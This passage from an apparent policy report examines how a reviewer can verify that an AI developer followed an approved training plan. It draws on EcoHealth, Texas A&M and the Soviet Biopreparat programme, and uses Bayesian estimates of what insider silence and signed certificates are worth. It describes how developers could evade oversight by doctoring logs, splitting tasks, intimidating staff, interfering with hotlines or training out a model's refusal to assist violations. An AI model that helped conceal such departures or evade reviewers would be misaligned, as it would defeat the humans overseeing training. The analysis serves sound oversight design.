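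NIH learned of the result from EcoHealth's own annual report, which was due by the end of September 2019. EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August 2021, 11 days after NIH asked for it. NIH's rules required its staff to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone did so for almost two years. EcoHealth's staff met the Wuhan scientists in person at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, but those meetings didn't lead to a notification either.

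#### EcoHealth's defence

EcoHealth said it had reported the data "as soon as we were made aware", in its April 2018 annual report. It argued that the figures in the two reports came from the same experiment and disputed that the virus had shown enhanced growth. NIH's experts thought the reports more likely described two different experiments. The auditors took no position on the science. They agreed with NIH that an annual report isn't immediate notification, but faulted NIH for never explaining what would count as immediate.

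If EcoHealth was right about the experiment, then NIH had the figures for more than three years without acting on them, which would also reflect badly on NIH. Democrats on the House committee that investigated the grant concluded that both reports arguably showed growth above the limit. A developer could likewise disclose a departure from its plan somewhere in a long annex and later say, truthfully, that it had told the reviewer.

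In November 2021, NIH asked EcoHealth for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files to settle whether there had been one experiment or two. EcoHealth didn't have them and forwarded the request to Wuhan, but NIH never received the records. Official accounts differ on whether EcoHealth had a contractual right to them. The auditors found that EcoHealth's agreements let it examine a partner's records, while NIH said the Wuhan agreement lacked the access clause that federal rules require. With or without that right, EcoHealth had no practical means of making a Chinese state laboratory hand over the records.

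A second dispute was easier to resolve because NIH kept the relevant logs itself. EcoHealth blamed the late report on being locked out of NIH's online system. NIH checked the logs and found that EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021 and had never been locked out.

#### Suspension and debarment

HHS debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years in 2023 and suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024. In January 2025, it debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years (Bloomberg Law, *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept*, 2025). Days before that decision, EcoHealth dismissed Daszak and offered to appoint an independent monitor and set up an ethics hotline. The HHS official who decided the case wrote that the changes came too late for him to believe they were authentic.

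The penalty was severe, but it came more than five years after the grant year in which the experiment took place. HHS's reasons included the missed notification, the late report, the lockout claim and the lack of effort to obtain the notebooks, so it didn't have to rely on the virus alone. A reviewer of training runs could use the same approach. If the approval makes failure to produce the grader's logs a violation in itself, the reviewer can act without first proving what the grader read.

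People at the reviewing agency can conceal things too. David Morens, a former NIAID adviser, agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy in a scheme involving COVID-19 records (CBS News, *David Morens, former NIAID adviser, pleads guilty in COVID-19 records scheme*).

### Infections that Texas A&M didn't report

American laboratories must register with the government to handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Each must name a responsible official, who acts for the institution, obtains approval for new kinds of work and makes sure that thefts, losses, releases and exposures are reported to the government. OpEdNews reports that the rules required an immediate report of an infection and a formal report within seven days.

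In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes high fevers, while cleaning a chamber used to spray germs at animals. That spring, tests showed that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the select agent programme, about the *Brucella* case in April 2007. That was a year after doctors confirmed the illness, according to the Sunshine Project, a nonprofit watchdog cited in CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*.

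The hospital telephoned both the professor in charge and the university's biosafety officer with the Q fever results, according to Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again*, so the right people at the university knew. The public found out because the Sunshine Project used public records laws to obtain the university's documents, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. The group had been looking into laboratories competing to host a new national biodefence centre. Reporting an infection during that competition would have been awkward for Texas A&M, but nobody has shown that this was why it kept quiet.

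On 30 June 2007, the CDC ordered the laboratory to stop all work on select agents. The following February, the government accepted Texas A&M's offer to pay a $1 million fine. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Select Agents and Toxins* lists the alleged failures, which included letting researchers spray select agents into the air before the responsible official had obtained the necessary approval. According to the official record, universities that settle such cases deny liability. But when reporters asked Texas A&M's president, Elsa Murano, whether the university acknowledged the breaches, she answered "Essentially, yes", according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*.

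Murano proposed the fine herself so that the university could resume its research sooner, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). The university was presumably more worried about losing months of work than about paying a million dollars, which is also the maximum fine for a single violation under SB 53. A reviewer who can delay a model's release therefore has a stronger threat than that fine.

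The same threat gives a laboratory a reason not to report. EcoHealth would have had to interrupt its own research under the 2016 wording, and Texas A&M could expect federal investigators. According to a 2007 newspaper report reproduced by UTMB, a Texas medical school, 350 facilities had permission to use select agents, but the CDC had heard of only 15 exposures since 2006. As with a company hotline that gets few calls, the low number doesn't show whether the other laboratories were careful.

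This kind of discovery would be even harder at AI developers. Public records laws covered Texas A&M because it is a state university, but they don't apply to a private company's internal emails. An outside group would have to wait for a leak, a lawsuit or a developer willing to share them.

### The secret inside a civilian company

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspection system, so each member largely relies on the others' word. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and was one of its three depositaries, yet it was expanding its weapons programme at the time. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973–74 that appeared to be a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines.

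Western governments had suspicions long before a witness came forward. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB took the hospital's records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue from the victims. In 1993 they were able to publish their findings from the tissue, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

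Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian organisation, was developing weapons, including antibiotic-resistant plague. By then, the programme had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 14 years.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. He described a larger programme than Pasechnik could have seen from one institute. He said it had prepared smallpox as a weapon and kept factories ready to produce anthrax by the ton in wartime. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), and in testimony to Congress, he said that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people at its height and the whole Soviet programme about 60,000.

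Most people in the Soviet biological weapons program probably didn't know exactly what they were working on. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes layers of cover stories. Outsiders were told that an institute did ordinary civilian research, and some of its staff were told that the secret work was for defence against foreign weapons. An AI developer's engineers may know just as little, though usually because nobody showed them the approved plan.

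But even if only one in 100 of Biopreparat's staff knew the truth, that would be 300 people. If each had an independent 5% chance of speaking out, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. Yet as far as the outside world could hear, they did stay silent until Pasechnik defected. Clearly their chances weren't independent, and 5% was far too high for people who risked prison and could rarely travel abroad. AI researchers can resign and post online the same afternoon, so a company would struggle to keep a secret shared by 300 of them for 14 years. But a secret about a training run might involve far fewer people, for example if only two engineers know what a grader read.

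#### What the visitors found

Pasechnik's information allowed Britain and the United States to ask specific questions. In May 1990 their ambassadors confronted the Soviet leadership, which denied everything but did agree to visits. A joint team went to four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, including Pasechnik's old institute. His former colleagues had 15 months to prepare, and Alibek later wrote that he had helped organise the concealment.

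David Kelly, a British member of the team, described the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials refused access to some laboratories, claiming quarantine rules, and argued with the visitors over a chamber for testing explosive releases of germs. At Vector, a virus research centre in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but their superiors then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts claimed that milling machines suited to making fine powders were for grinding salt.

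The visitors found no finished weapons, but the equipment matched Pasechnik's account much better than it matched the official one. His testimony helped them choose the sites and understand what they saw there. Without it, they would hardly have noticed a milling machine in a pharmaceutical institute.

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to further visits that September. The visitors went to civilian sites and found more evidence of large production capacity. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to the British and Americans, so parts of the two defectors' accounts remain unconfirmed. Other scientists have doubted some of Alibek's more dramatic claims, such as his account of work on combining smallpox with Ebola.

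Both men held senior posts, which helps explain why they knew so much and why foreign governments listened. The equivalent at an AI developer might be the head of reinforcement learning, who is also one of the people a reviewer would ask to sign the certificate. Alibek was likewise both an official who vouched for his program and an insider who exposed it. He helped deceive the visitors in 1991 and described the deception after he left.

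### The new certificate for biological research

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Its main target is dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work that could give a pathogen or toxin certain harmful properties, such as spreading more easily, with potentially serious consequences for society. The order directed agencies to put four terms into every federal grant or contract for life-science research:

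- The recipient agrees that complying with the order and related regulations in all respects is material to the government's decision to pay.
- The recipient certifies that it doesn't operate, take part in or fund dangerous gain-of-function research, or other risky life-science research abroad, that fails to comply with the order and its policies.
- The government may treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the researcher's institution.
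- A violator may lose current funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The False Claims Act, the law behind the settlements over defence contractors' cybersecurity, applies because of the first term. Someone who knowingly makes a false statement that is material to a federal payment can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a university that certifies its laboratories' work without asking them could be liable, even though an equally careless executive would not be liable under section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley. Insiders can also start False Claims Act cases, as they did against the defence contractors.

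In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a requirement is not material just because the government labels it so. The label is relevant, but judges should also consider how the government responds when it learns of violations. If NIH kept paying grantees that it knew had missed a notification, a defendant could argue that the requirement hardly mattered. The same argument would weaken a reviewer's case for punishing a departure from an approved training plan if the reviewer had let several earlier ones pass.

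#### The policy of July 2026

The order asked for a policy within 120 days, but officials took more than 14 months. The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, replaced earlier rules that relied mainly on lists of pathogens. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy could apply to research on any biological agent that might produce certain dangerous outcomes. Institutions must evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life-science research, appoint a responsible official and train researchers every year. They must also monitor some research that the federal government doesn't fund. The penalties for a false certificate are much the same as those in the order.

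The policy bans funding for seven categories of research. Work that might fall into one of them goes to an independent committee, which makes a decision that funding agencies used to make. That should help with cases like the EcoHealth grant, where NIAID decided that its own grantee's work didn't need further review. But somebody still has to recognise the risk and refer the project. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, approves of much of the policy and notes that it puts responsibility on the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. This person understands the experiment best and is usually also the one who most wants to do it.

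Other scientists object to the wording. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, and those were still on hold in September 2026.

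Vague terms weaken a certificate in two ways. A scientist who honestly reads the definition narrowly can sign while doing work that the government meant to ban, and it would be hard to prove that the statement was knowingly false. A more nervous scientist may abandon harmless work because the whole university could lose its funding over a mistake. Agencies had up to 120 days, until the second half of November, to issue guidance on applying the policy, so it is too early to know whether the certificate makes anyone more truthful.

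The US government could require a similar certificate in its contracts with AI developers. The False Claims Act could then apply to a false certificate if compliance with approved plans were material to payment. This requirement would not cover developers that sell nothing to the government. Most frontier developers earn far more from other customers, so losing government contracts would hurt them less than losing NIH grants hurt EcoHealth.

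### Notebooks, tissue and log files

In biology, physical evidence can survive a cover-up. Tissue from the Sverdlovsk victims was still informative 14 years after their deaths, and a laboratory with the right materials could rebuild EcoHealth's chimera and measure its growth again. For a training run, the closest equivalent is the finished weights, but they may show no sign of a breach of the grader rule, and repeating the run to check would take months.

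Training run records are digital, so they are much easier to search than handwritten notebooks in Wuhan. An engineer can also copy a configuration file in seconds, though they may lose their job for it. But whoever controls the storage can delete or edit a log just as quickly, perhaps without leaving anything like the tissue that the two pathologists kept. NIH could disprove the lockout claim because the logs were on its own system. If a developer holds the only copy of its grader's inputs, the reviewer is in the same position as NIH when it asked for the notebooks.

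## How far should silence and a signature move a reviewer's confidence?

Suppose the developer holds the only copy of its graders' inputs, and the reviewer must decide without them. No employee has reported a departure from the plan, and the chief technology officer has signed a detailed certificate. How reassuring this is depends on how often a company that had departed from its plan would also have no employee reports and a signed certificate.

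### What hearing nothing is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The reviewer starts with a probability that the run departed from its plan, then asks how likely the evidence would be if it had departed and how likely if it hadn't. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, a higher ratio makes a departure more likely, and a lower ratio makes it less likely. The rule works on odds, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

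odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of runs depart from their plans, that insiders expose 5.7% of these departures, and that they mistakenly report 2% of clean runs. The 5.7% is the earlier estimate for corporate fraud (17% of one third) before rounding.

Out of 10,000 runs, 1,000 would depart from their plans. Insiders would report 57 of these, leaving 943 unreported. Of the 9,000 runs that followed their plans, 180 would be reported by mistake, leaving 8,820 unreported. Departures would therefore make up 943 of the 9,763 unreported runs, or 9.7%, so a reviewer who hears no report should lower the estimated chance of a departure from 10% to 9.7%.

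| What might have revealed a departure | Share of departures revealed | Likelihood ratio of hearing nothing | Chance of a departure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, at the rate for corporate fraud | 5.7% | 0.96 | 9.7% |
| Insiders, if they exposed a third | 33% | 0.68 | 7.0% |
| A technical check that catches most departures | 90% | 0.10 | 1.1% |

The last row assumes that the technical check also raises a false alarm on 2% of clean runs.

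#### Do the inputs hold up?

*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper about forbidden uses of AI in academic publishing, points out that nobody can interpret a detector's score without assuming how common violations are. The 10% starting figure has some support from finance. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. But 10% may be too low for the grader rule, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both broken by accident. The starting figure greatly affects the reviewer's final estimate but has very little effect on how far silence moves it. For example, silence moves a reviewer who starts at 30% to 29%.

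Nobody has measured how often employees make mistaken reports about clean training runs, but the assumed 2% rate can be compared with substantiation rates. In the example, 57 of 237 reports are correct, or 24%, which is close to the 22% of reactor concerns that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission substantiated. If insiders exposed a third of departures, 65% of reports would be correct. That is higher than the substantiation rate for company hotlines, so 2% may be a little low in that case. Raising it to 3.7% would make half the reports correct, but would change the 7.0% in the table only to 7.1%.

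The 5.7% is the weakest input, because it combines two studies with different samples. An earlier version of Dyck and colleagues' study of who exposes fraud credited employees with 19% of the detected cases instead of 17%, but using that figure only changes the result from 9.7% to 9.6%. The reporting channel may also be broken. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) cites a field study in which Eugene Soltes tried to make reports at almost 250 firms and met at least one obstacle in 20% of cases. Emails bounced, phone lines were dead, and one person who answered didn't know the number was the whistleblowing hotline. If a fifth of all reports never arrived, the 7.0% would become 7.6%.

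Accidents matter more than any of these adjustments, because nobody can report a departure that nobody has noticed. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% probability that the run departed from its plan. If half of departures are unnoticed accidents and insiders expose a third of the rest, silence lowers that probability only to about 8.5%.

### Adding the signature

Suppose that two thirds of the companies that departed from their plans would still sign the certificate, as would 98% of compliant companies. The two thirds roughly matches Rice and Weber's finding that about two out of three companies with weak controls had reported them as effective. The 98% is in line with the first mass certification in 2002, when more than 95% of companies signed on time. A company that departed on purpose would probably be more willing to sign than one with a weak control, as HealthSouth was willing to sign.

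The likelihood ratio of a signature is then 0.67 ÷ 0.98, or 0.68. If insiders expose a third of departures, and signing is independent of silence, the signature lowers the chance of a departure from 7.0% to 4.9%.

But the violators that keep their staff quiet may be the same ones that get an officer to sign. In that case every violator with silent staff also has a signature, as does nearly every compliant company, so the signature doesn't help distinguish the two groups and the figure stays at 7.0%. This assumes that the few compliant companies without a signature are the ones that had a mistaken report. Otherwise the figure rises to 7.2%. A reviewer who multiplied the two likelihood ratios would then be counting the same evidence twice.

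At the lower rate of insider reports, the overlap matters much less. Starting from 9.7%, the signature lowers the chance of a violation to 6.8% if signing is independent of staff silence, and to 7.0% if the violators who sign are the same ones whose staff stay silent. Nearly every violator has silent staff at that rate, so almost all the reassurance comes from assuming that a third of violators would refuse to sign. If 95% of violators signed, the chance would be 9.4%, and the reviewer would have learned almost nothing from either the silence or the signature.

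#### One management behind both

Silence and a false signature can realistically occur together because the same managers influence both. An executive who orders a forbidden training stage can limit who hears about it, decide those people's pay and promotion, and choose which officer signs. If the head of data is too frightened to report the stage, they will probably sign the sub-certification out of the same fear.

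*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found a link between stock options and silence, which is some evidence of this. Fortune (2017) reports that options rose 14% during misreporting in a sample of 663 firms that faced litigation over their accounts. Chief executives were certifying those accounts for much of the period. However, another researcher called the evidence "largely circumstantial" in a published discussion of the study.

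A developer could also interfere with the reports. Baker and colleagues warn that a country under inspection might block or alter whistleblowers' messages as well as retaliate against them. A company has less power than a state, but it runs its own internal hotline and could block or alter reports sent through it.

Even an honest reviewer can help a wrongdoer keep witnesses quiet by responding too predictably. In *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013) analyse a game in which an official relies on a witness to catch a wrongdoer, who can threaten to punish the witness if the official intervenes. If the official intervenes whenever the witness speaks, the wrongdoer knows when to carry out the threat, so the witness says nothing. They call this "silent corruption" and propose that the official intervene less predictably.

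Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider how an audit of an AI developer can expose the person whose report prompted it. If only two engineers know what a grader read, and an auditor asks about graders a week after one of them reports it, the company can infer that one of them made a report. Choosing some audits at random would give the engineers some cover, but the auditor would pick the most-reported target less often. If the auditor wants the company's chance of correctly inferring a report to be at most 10 percentage points above its chance of a false alarm, the simplest scheme, which sometimes ignores the reports and picks a target at random, can pick the most-reported target at most 10 points more often than chance. Adding random noise to the running count of reports did substantially better in their simulations.

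The HealthSouth finance chief who went to prosecutors showed that signatures and silence don't have to go together. If demanding signatures regularly made somebody talk, the violators that obtained signatures would tend not to be the ones whose staff stayed silent. If those two groups overlapped as little as the example allows, a signature and silence together would lower the chance of a departure to 3.7%. The possible range is therefore 3.7% to about 7%, and a reviewer without evidence about the particular company should stay near the top of it.

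### How many people would have to stay quiet?

If each witness independently has a 5% chance of reporting a departure, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of n witnesses reports it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 10% for two witnesses, 34% for eight and 92% for fifty. If all of them stay silent, the chance of a departure falls from 10% to 9.3% with two witnesses, 7.0% with eight and 0.9% with fifty. Silence from fifty independent witnesses would be slightly stronger evidence than the technical check. The grader rule may have only two witnesses, and fewer if AI systems write and review the code.

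The 5% was an assumption. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate such a rate from real secrets, to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have come out long ago. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year, his model gives the chance L of exposure within t years as

φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

L = 1 − exp(−φt)

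He estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People he counted | Years until exposure | Chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | About 4 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | About 4 in a million |
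| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | About 245 in a million |

At the lowest of these rates, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure. Fifty witnesses to a departure from the plan would have between a 0.02% and a 1.2% chance of exposing it in a year, compared with 92% if each witness had a 5% chance. Grimes designed the model to show that huge conspiracies fail, but it also implies that small ones last, and he attributes continued secrecy mainly to keeping the number of people involved low.

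#### What the critics found

But his estimates are shaky. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the figure of 30,000 counts the NSA's entire workforce, even though only hundreds or even tens of people may have known about the programme. If 30 people knew, p would be about 0.4%, and fifty witnesses would have a 17% chance of exposing a departure from the plan within a year.

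Another error has the opposite effect. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the ones that didn't. The true rate of exposure could be lower than a sample of exposed secrets suggests, for the same reason that employees' share of detected frauds isn't a detection rate.

Robbins also noticed that some of the curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time as conspirators died, although a secret stays exposed once it gets out. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation in a published *Correction*. The change makes no difference when the number of people stays constant, as it roughly would for a training run.

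Hagen's best objection is to Grimes's assumption that any leak exposes the secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also spoke out before Edward Snowden did in 2013, but only Snowden brought proof. A reviewer who can look at the grader's configuration is in a much better position than the newspapers were, because an employee only needs to say where to look.

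Hagen also relays a point by M Dentith, another philosopher, that the people who exposed the three secrets hadn't taken part in them but had worked nearby and found out. So the count of witnesses to a departure should include anyone likely to come across the configuration later, as well as the people who wrote it.

#### Why witnesses aren't independent

Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected equation but still treats leaks as independent. Suppose instead that colleagues share their fear, so that at two thirds of companies everyone is too afraid to report, and at the rest each witness has a 15% chance of reporting. The average chance that a witness reports is still 5%.

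| Witnesses | Chance of a report, independent | Chance of a departure after silence | Chance of a report, shared fear | Chance of a departure after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9.3% | 9% | 9.3% |
| 8 | 34% | 7.0% | 24% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.9% | 33% | 7.0% |

If the people who know share the same fear, the chance of a report is at most one third, however many of them there are. Even 5,000 silent witnesses would leave the reviewer's estimate at 7.0%.

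Extra witnesses can even make a report less likely. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory game in which one player divided a pot of money whose size only some of the others knew. When a single insider could reveal the size, close to 60% did so. When two insiders could reveal it and neither stood to gain, the share of insiders who did so fell to 20%. If each acts independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 36%, which is still lower than with a single insider. Nobody in the game risked a career, so the percentages won't carry over to a developer, but it is easy to imagine two engineers each waiting for the other. The drop disappeared when insiders stood to gain from speaking, which supports offering rewards, as California's law does not.

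The weight of silence as evidence depends on what insiders stand to lose or gain by speaking, as well as on how many insiders there are. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectible" for a conspiracy whose members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving it. A reviewer can reasonably take some reassurance from silence at a developer where staff have reported problems before and kept their jobs, but silence is much weaker evidence where the last person to share a technical detail with an outsider was fired.

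### When somebody speaks or refuses to sign

A report changes the reviewer's confidence much more than silence does. In the example with 10,000 runs, a report of any kind raises the chance of a departure from 10% to 24%. If insiders exposed a third of departures, a report would raise it to 65%. When reports are rare, silence can lower the chance only slightly, because the average over all the runs must still be 10%. The large increase for the 237 runs with a report is balanced by a small decrease for each of the other 9,763.

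A report that names the grader, the job and the week should count for more. Suppose employees make such reports about 3% of runs that depart from the plan and 0.1% of clean runs. The likelihood ratio is then 30, and one report raises the chance of a departure from 10% to 77%. No study gives those two rates, but the ratio would have to be far lower for the reviewer to sensibly ignore the report. Even a 24% chance of a departure is enough to justify asking for the configuration file, though far too low to justify punishing anyone.

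Rewards might produce more reports without making each one less reliable. Dyck and colleagues found that payments for exposing fraud against the US government increased detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

A refusal to sign is similarly strong evidence. On the figures used for the certificate, a third of violators would refuse and only 2% of compliant companies would, so a refusal by itself raises the chance of a departure from 10% to 65%. But this depends on honest officers being willing to sign. If the certificate required an unqualified oath about things nobody could check, lawyers might advise 20% of compliant companies not to sign, and a refusal would then raise the chance only to 16%. For a refusal to be strong evidence, a reviewer should therefore ask only for statements that an honest officer can verify.

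### Is deterrence the real purpose?

Someone could object that this arithmetic misjudges both channels, because their main purpose is to prevent departures. A manager who expects an employee to talk, or who has to sign a certificate, may decide to follow the plan. This deterrence differs from detection because it lowers the 10% before the reviewer has any evidence about a particular run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same distinction when it discusses world leaders publicly declaring secret AI research a serious offence. That could make such projects less likely, but it isn't verification in the usual sense.

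For deliberate departures, the objection is largely right. Berger and Lee attributed a 12% to 22% fall in accounting fraud to the SEC's rewards. A similar effect here would lower the starting figure from 10% to between 7.8% and 8.8%, several times the reduction from silence at the fraud-study rate. Deterrence can also work when detection is poor, provided the penalty is large. If two independent witnesses give a 10% chance of a report, a $1 million fine costs a violator $100,000 on average. If the reviewer could hold back a model, costing the developer $2 billion, the average would be $200 million.

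But deterrence can't replace the reviewer's work. It doesn't directly prevent accidents, which account for every confirmed departure in frontier training so far. Nobody has measured its effect on training runs, and the estimate from finance comes from a programme that pays whistleblowers.

A reviewer also can't observe whether deterrence is working in a particular company. The hotline may be quiet and the certificate signed because the developer fears exposure, or because its staff are too afraid of the developer to report a problem. General evidence that deterrence works would lower the starting figure equally in both cases.

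A reviewer could also count deterrence twice. The companies behind the 10% estimate already faced regulators, auditors and shareholder lawsuits, so the figure already reflects the deterrent effect of those threats. Only additional deterrence should lower it. A starting figure above 10% might be appropriate for a developer whose training runs get less outside scrutiny than a listed company's accounts.

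## How can insider reports, certificates and technical records be made to check one another?

A lack of insider reports and a signed certificate add little to each other as evidence, because the same managers can influence both. They are stronger evidence if a reviewer can compare them with something those managers don't control, such as the answers of an engineer chosen at random or a log that nobody can edit afterwards. The most detailed proposals for doing this come from research on international agreements, in which one country has to judge how another used its chips.

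### Staff interviews and protected visits

Baker and colleagues would supplement their technical layers with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. All three rely on large groups finding it hard to collude without a leak. Published credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But most of those people would know nothing about a particular departure from the approved plan, and perhaps two would know what one grader read.

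Unlike a whistleblower, an interviewee may reveal a violation without realising it. In the scheme, the interviewer asks employees to check the developer's declarations about their own work, or to describe facts that should match those declarations. An engineer who has never read the approved plan can still mention that a grader receives the whole transcript, and a reviewer who has read the plan will recognise that this departs from it. Interviews therefore help when different people know the plan and the run, but they don't help with a bug that nobody has noticed.

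The interviewees would include researchers and engineers who worked on the declared run, managers who could have ordered a violation, and staff who oversee the computing clusters. To look for hidden data centres, the verifier would also talk to builders, suppliers and finance staff. A developer might send only loyal employees, or even impostors, though an impostor could expose the deception. Baker and colleagues suggest checking names against publication records and social media, testing whether people know what their job requires, and confirming that the number of staff is normal for the work.

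One proposal assumes that a state may film its workers and tamper with their computers, so an encrypted message isn't safe enough. Instead, relevant employees would regularly make short visits to a nearby building that the verifier controls. If everyone stays for the same length of time, a visit doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower.

To protect trade secrets, the developer and the verifier would agree in advance on what the verifier may ask and what staff may disclose. An employee could describe a violation and say where to look, but couldn't hand over model weights, data or code. The developer could ask staff afterwards whether the verifier had pressed them for secrets. A suspicious developer could also use that conversation to find out what staff had told the verifier, so the rules should forbid asking about their answers.

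Sometimes an employee needs to check a declaration that the verifier isn't allowed to read. The developer would load it onto a supervised computer, and the employee would read it while a representative of each side sat in the room, unable to see the screen. The verifier would take away only a hash of the file and use it to confirm that the developer had made the same declaration elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues don't know whether any of these measures would work against a developer that splits up tasks and chooses loyal people. They decline to recommend developing better lie detectors, which might help, because of the potential for abuse. They suggest a rule could make up for witnesses lost to automation by requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could train that behaviour out of its models, but whoever did the training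 would be a witness.

### What changes for a domestic regulator

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups whistleblowers with satellite images and financial intelligence as sources that a country can use without the suspect's permission, unlike interviews, code reviews and audits of training records. The paper lists ways to evade each method, such as keeping the project small, doctoring logs, or doing the work in an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer. It proposes combining methods with different weaknesses.

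Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more sceptical about interviews. They think a right to question designated staff is useful when the stakes are low but has severe limits when they are high, because the other side can keep witnesses away. They also point out that a team can show what it did much more easily than a country can show that no other team exists. They put most of their hope in hardware and cryptography.

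*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the furthest-reaching plan, a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, including the example run, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Auditors from the United States and China would work inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblower protection would cover contractors, suppliers, officials and family members, void any non-disclosure agreement that prevented reporting, and include asylum. If the treaty's council received credible information, it could call for an inspection, which could take place within 24 hours of the call. But the council must agree by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself.

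A domestic regulator has an easier task because it can make interviews and inspections a condition of approval, and courts can protect staff who would otherwise need asylum. Scher and colleagues make payments to whistleblowers optional because a government might see them as paying its citizens to defect, but this concern hardly arises domestically. An engineer can also contact the regulator from her own phone without state surveillance, though using a company laptop would not be safe.

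In a domestic inquiry, interviewees may refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them, and the developer will want its lawyer in the room. A government that buys the developer's models may prefer not to find that a training run departed from its plan. A private reviewer has none of a regulator's powers unless the developer grants them by contract.

### Rewards, protection and a competent office

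Wasil and colleagues cite three SEC whistleblowers who shared $83 million, a fifth of a $415 million settlement, for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. The SEC awards whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Beri and Baker would offer a larger share for AI unless the penalties were very large, because developers stand to gain more from breaking the rules and staff give up more by reporting it. They would always keep the award below the penalty so that a company and an employee couldn't break the law together, pay the fine and split the profit.

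Paying insiders a share of the penalty suits training runs badly. If the developer quickly fixes an accident, there may be no fine to share. An engineer who finds a faulty grader in its first week might earn more by waiting until the fault had affected the whole run. A regulator could instead pay a fixed sum, perhaps $250,000, for any confirmed departure from the approved plan that the developer hadn't disclosed, and fund it from the fees developers pay for approval. That would at least cover a lawyer and some months without a salary. It could also tempt an engineer to plant a fault for a friend to find, so the regulator should refuse to pay anyone involved in deliberately causing the fault.

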